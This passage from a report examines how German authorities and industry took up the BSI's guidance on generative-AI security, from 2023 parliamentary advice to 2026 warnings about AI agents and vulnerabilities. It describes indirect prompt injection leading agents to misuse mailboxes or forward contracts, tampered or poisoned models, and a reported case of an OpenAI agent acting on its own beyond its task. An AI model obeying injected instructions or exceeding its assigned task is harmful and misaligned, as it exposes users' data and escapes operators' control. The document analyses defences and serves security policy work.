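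Researchers are working on such comparisons. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) adds defences cumulatively and examines which of them covers which entry in a list of ten LLM risks from the security foundation OWASP, and how well this protection holds up when attackers reword their inputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at defences outside the model. Tests of this kind would usefully supplement the BSI's table, especially if the attackers in them know the defence and adapt to it, because a filter that stops a fixed collection of old attacks may fail against a new one.

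### AI agents in 2026

Rights became a more urgent issue with AI agents, which are LLM-based systems that plan tasks and carry them out with other software. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that attracted a lot of attention in early 2026, runs on the user's own device or server and takes orders through a messenger such as WhatsApp. The BSI recommended it only for IT professionals who know how to configure and secure a server, and advised running it on a dedicated system or in a sandbox (an isolated environment), according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.

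The BSI was particularly critical of "skills", the add-ons that govern how the assistant interacts with its surroundings. Users share them on various portals, and many contained malware. A configuration error could also let a stranger take over the server. In one advisory, the BSI (2026) warned that an anonymous remote attacker could run any code through OpenClaw. In another, *OpenClaw* (2026) of 22 February, it rated several vulnerabilities as medium in severity.

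The recommended sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but if the user gives the agent access to a mailbox, an injected instruction can still make the agent misuse it.

At the time, the BSI was still working on security criteria and best practices for agents. Its joint paper with the French agency ANSSI, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), already contains principles that suit agents, such as limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a 30-page guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the guide, which the BSI did not co-publish, as the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically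 on agents.

*Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (n-tv, 2026) reports that in August, after an OpenAI agent had acted on its own, the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers in cyberspace but also saw opportunities. An agent that goes beyond its task can do damage without any injected instruction, and input filters don't help when there is no malicious input to block. Restricting the agent's rights limits the damage whether or not an instruction was injected.

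BSI president Claudia Plattner has called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The countermeasures in the main report depend heavily on that industry. An operator can revoke an assistant's permission to send email, but only the developer can carry out countermeasures M4 and M5 and keep poisoned data out of the model.

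## How German industry and government have used the guidance

German authorities, associations and companies circulate and cite the BSI's guidance on generative AI, but that alone does not show that anyone follows it. A rule, contract or product changed because of the guidance would be better evidence, but such evidence is much harder to find.

### Advice to parliament in May 2023

The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, three weeks after the main report came out. The BSI (2023) answered 13 of the committee's 18 questions in writing and referred members to the report for details. One of the five questions it left blank was about the next stages of generative AI and mentioned AI agents.

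The BSI wanted regulation to be based on the risks of each specific use, so a model that filters job applications would have to meet stricter requirements than the same model writing advertising copy. It therefore saw no point in distinguishing between generative and other AI. It interpreted the draft of the EU's AI Act as imposing duties indirectly on developers of foundation models (large general models that others build on) if their models ended up in high-risk applications.

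The final Act sorts applications by risk, as the draft did, but it also regulates general-purpose models directly. Models with "systemic risks" have to meet extra requirements such as red teaming, as the industry association Bitkom explains in its *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025). The hearing shows what the BSI advised, but not whether its advice changed the law.

The BSI told the committee that suitable test criteria, methods and tools for proving that a system meets its requirements did not yet exist. For an AI product in the cloud, the evidence might have to come from the suppliers of its hardware, software, platform and data, who may be subject to different countries' laws. The BSI wanted international standards for such proof to have the highest priority.

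The committee also asked about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The BSI supported the letter's call for research on safety but rejected the pause, because nobody could effectively check compliance. It preferred to educate the public and to keep such systems out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests.

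The agency said no fully reliable method existed for detecting or marking AI-generated text. It still wanted providers to use watermarks, because misuse then takes more work. It also thought selected authorities or researchers should get confidential access to the parameters of important models so that they could develop better detection methods.

### Circulation and citation

Much of the guidance's circulation comes from the BSI's own outreach. In March 2024 its president presented the agency's AI work to the first conference of Germany's digital ministers. The slides, Plattner's *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (2024), also mention the lack of a legal framework. The conference's website includes them as an annex, which shows that the ministers received them but not what they did with them. In insurance, the actuaries' magazine printed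 an article on AI and cybersecurity by Zimmer, but Zimmer works for the BSI, so the article doesn't show that insurers have adopted any of the guidance.

The technology press has also covered the guidance. The Decoder reported on the November 2025 guide to evasion attacks and highlighted its warning that even leading providers struggle to defend against them. The trade site CloudComputing-Insider's list of articles about the agency shows the same headline three times between 26 January and 16 February 2026, stating that language models can be deliberately undermined, according to the BSI.

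Baden-Württemberg's state cybersecurity agency (CSBW) published a factsheet on AI-supported attacks, *KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe und Verteidigungsstrategien* (2024). Its first source is the BSI's April 2024 paper on the threat landscape, rather than the BSI's main report. The citation does not show whether the state protects its own chatbots as the BSI recommends.

### What Bitkom and Plattform Lernende Systeme took from the BSI

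Bitkom represents more than 2,200 companies in the digital sector, so its guide could bring the BSI's ideas to many businesses. The chapter on attacks divides them into data poisoning, model evasion and model extraction, much as the BSI does. Jan Ibisch, who works in the BSI's unit for security in AI, wrote the chapter, so the two classifications are hardly independent.

The guide cites the BSI's July 2023 warning on indirect prompt injection and its 2022 study of neural networks, and refers companies to the BSI's C5 and AIC4 catalogues for cloud services. It does not cite the main report, although version 2.0 was already available. It describes indirect prompt injection in a passage on the risks of LLMs, whereas the BSI classifies it under evasion.

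The main report and the Bitkom guide differ most on how likely attacks are. The main report gives no probabilities and leaves that judgement to each organisation's risk analysis. In the Bitkom guide, two employees of the Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit, a federally owned research funder, write that documented attacks on AI weaknesses hardly matter compared with conventional cyberattacks. They cite a 2023 survey of 139 industrial users of AI. About 17% of respondents reported attempts to deceive or bypass their systems, but the researchers could identify only three evasion attacks and two poisoning attacks.

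Attacks on AI are currently rare because they take preparation, time, access to data or to the model, and a good understanding of the technology, while an ordinary break-in usually takes fewer resources. The guide still predicts a clear increase in attacks on AI and recommends that researchers use the present "Ruhephase" (quiet phase) to improve protection.

This is plausible for attacks on a company's training data but less convincing for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker may need only an email address and a well-worded sentence. A 2023 survey also provides little evidence about assistants that read messages and web pages for their users, so the low numbers are not a good reason to postpone safeguards for such assistants.

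In 2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, published Houdeau and Peissner's white paper for companies, *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen*. The paper cites BSI publications from 2023 and 2025 at several points. It adopts the agency's view that generative AI is powerful but critical for security, and its principle of "security by design", which means planning protection from the start. It also follows the BSI in arguing that companies can realise the benefits only if they regulate and control the use of the technology.

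The white paper focuses more than the main report on how a company organises its work. Its recommendations include clear responsibilities, training and early involvement of staff. It also warns about employees who use AI tools without telling the IT department, often on private devices, because nobody can retrieve confidential data once it has reached an outside provider.

One proposal is for companies to run small language models on their own hardware, which would keep trade secrets in-house and reduce dependence on large providers. However, instructions hidden in a document can still manipulate a small model, and someone may have tampered with the model before the company downloaded it, a risk the BSI lists as R19. Companies would therefore still need the BSI's measures against these attacks.

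### Little evidence of adoption

The BSI's 2025 catalogue of criteria for generative AI is the clearest step from advice towards a rule for public administration. Authorities can check a system against it, but its publication does not show how many do.

Many companies in Germany have been slow to meet even a legal duty on cybersecurity. The country's law on the NIS2 directive required the companies it covers to register with the authorities by 6 March 2026 or risk fines of up to €500,000. According to Myra Security's *Trending Topics Cybersecurity* (2026), about 10,500 of the roughly 29,000 companies had still not registered by early summer, and the BSI extended the deadline to the end of July. Following the main report is voluntary, and putting its 20 countermeasures into practice is much more work than registering, so it would be rash to assume that companies follow it just because they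 know about it.

### The judgement on malware from 2024 to 2026

Versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the main report found no noticeable increase in malware due to LLMs and treated expertise as the limiting factor for attackers. The BSI went into more detail in its threat paper of April 2024, which it gave exclusively to a German technology news site. According to heise online's *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks* (2024), the agency considered LLMs capable of writing simple malware but had found none that could write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own. It also said AI could not independently find and exploit "zero-days", security flaws with no update yet. The BSI thought agents that could break into any infrastructure by themselves were unlikely to appear in the near future, and Plattner expected no significant breakthroughs in LLMs soon.

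The agency did see serious problems elsewhere. People could no longer spot phishing emails by their spelling mistakes, and models trained on leaked databases were better at guessing passwords. Heise still found the assessment strikingly less alarmist than that of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In January 2024 the British agency had warned of massive problems in the short term, particularly with ransomware, and of a further increase from 2025, and its forecast has proved more accurate.

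The BSI's tone changed in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. Plattner now expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The BSI had talked to the developers but had not yet been able to test the model, so it still depended on what the manufacturer was willing to explain, three years after asking for official access to important models.

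### The warning of June 2026

In late June 2026 the BSI issued a security advisory on AI-supported attacks. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Dresden Institute for Data Protection, gives the fullest account of the advisory and quotes it at length. According to the BSI, AI greatly reduces the effort and time that attacks require and makes it easier for newcomers to carry them out. People now discover more vulnerabilities and attackers exploit them sooner, so defences that used to be adequate are under considerable pressure.

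The BSI is also reported to have warned of a "structural advantage" for attackers. That phrase comes from PulseAugur's *German cybersecurity agency warns of AI risks for attackers*, an automatic summary of a single Mastodon post, which is weak evidence for the exact wording. The argument is better documented. Myra Security reports that the BSI joined the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a statement that attackers benefit from speed, reach and automation while defenders have to keep their operations running.

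Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw the manufacturer has fixed. The IT company famesystems explains in *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026) that this now takes only hours, and that attackers can then target everyone who has not installed the update. Defenders can't simply install every update immediately, because a faulty one may take down their own services.

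The advantage may not be permanent. Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft access to Mythos so they could find and close gaps in their software first. The BSI recommends that organisations use AI to check their own systems, as a supplement to other tools.

The June warning contradicts the idea that an attacker's expertise is still the limiting factor. It does not directly refute the earlier statement about the amount of malware, since it mainly concerns vulnerabilities and how quickly attackers exploit them.

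The BSI's annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), supports the more pessimistic view. It covers July 2025 to June 2026 and raises the agency's assessment from "tense" to "tense to critical" because of developments in AI and in attacks that exploit vulnerabilities. The email provider mailbox summarises the figures in *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026). Attackers took an average of eight days to exploit a new vulnerability, down from almost two months a year earlier. The BSI's new index of the overall situation rose by 50% to an average of 170 points, with 2024 set at 100. The index combines several factors, so it does not show how much of the increase is due to AI.

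Famesystems cites a lower figure from the security company Mandiant, a median of minus seven days, which means that exploitation typically begins a week before an update exists. Both this figure and the BSI's average of eight days leave companies very little time, but the two are hard to compare because one unusually slow or fast case affects an average more than a median.

### Reactions from companies and ministries

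Companies took up the June warning quickly, often to advertise their own services. In *More AI. More productivity. More responsibility*, Deutsche Telekom calls the warning a message to management and offers free initial consultations on AI and security. An external security officer for businesses wrote the Dresden Institute's article. These texts spread the BSI's message but don't show that customers acted on it.

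The Dresden Institute for Data Protection lists the BSI's recommendations: keep an inventory of all systems, separate networks, install updates quickly, record and monitor events, and check access rights, backups and multi-factor authentication. These are established measures for protecting ordinary IT, here against attackers who use AI, whereas much of the main report is about protecting AI systems themselves. The advisory does cover direct and indirect prompt injection, but a company could follow every measure on this list and still have an email assistant that forwards contracts to outsiders.

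Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt presented a bill on active cyber defence to the Bundestag on 25 June. In the *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), he described it as a switch from investigating attacks to repelling them. The bill can't have been a response to the warning, which came at about the same time as the speech, because a bill takes much longer than a few days to prepare.

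The National Security Council's decision to set up an AI institute gives the BSI a more direct role. According to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*, the institute is to assess powerful AI models and advise the government, and will start as a virtual organisation with staff and resources from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) reports that Bitkom wants an independent institute on the British model.

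Such an institute would still need access to the models, most of which come from the United States. According to Myra Security, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to shut down its two newest models worldwide within 90 minutes, and customers lost access without warning. The BSI's main report lists dependence on the provider among the risks of proper use, but neither the customers nor the BSI could do anything about the shutdown. In October, Plattner publicly accused the leading AI providers of being lax about cybersecurity, according to *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026).
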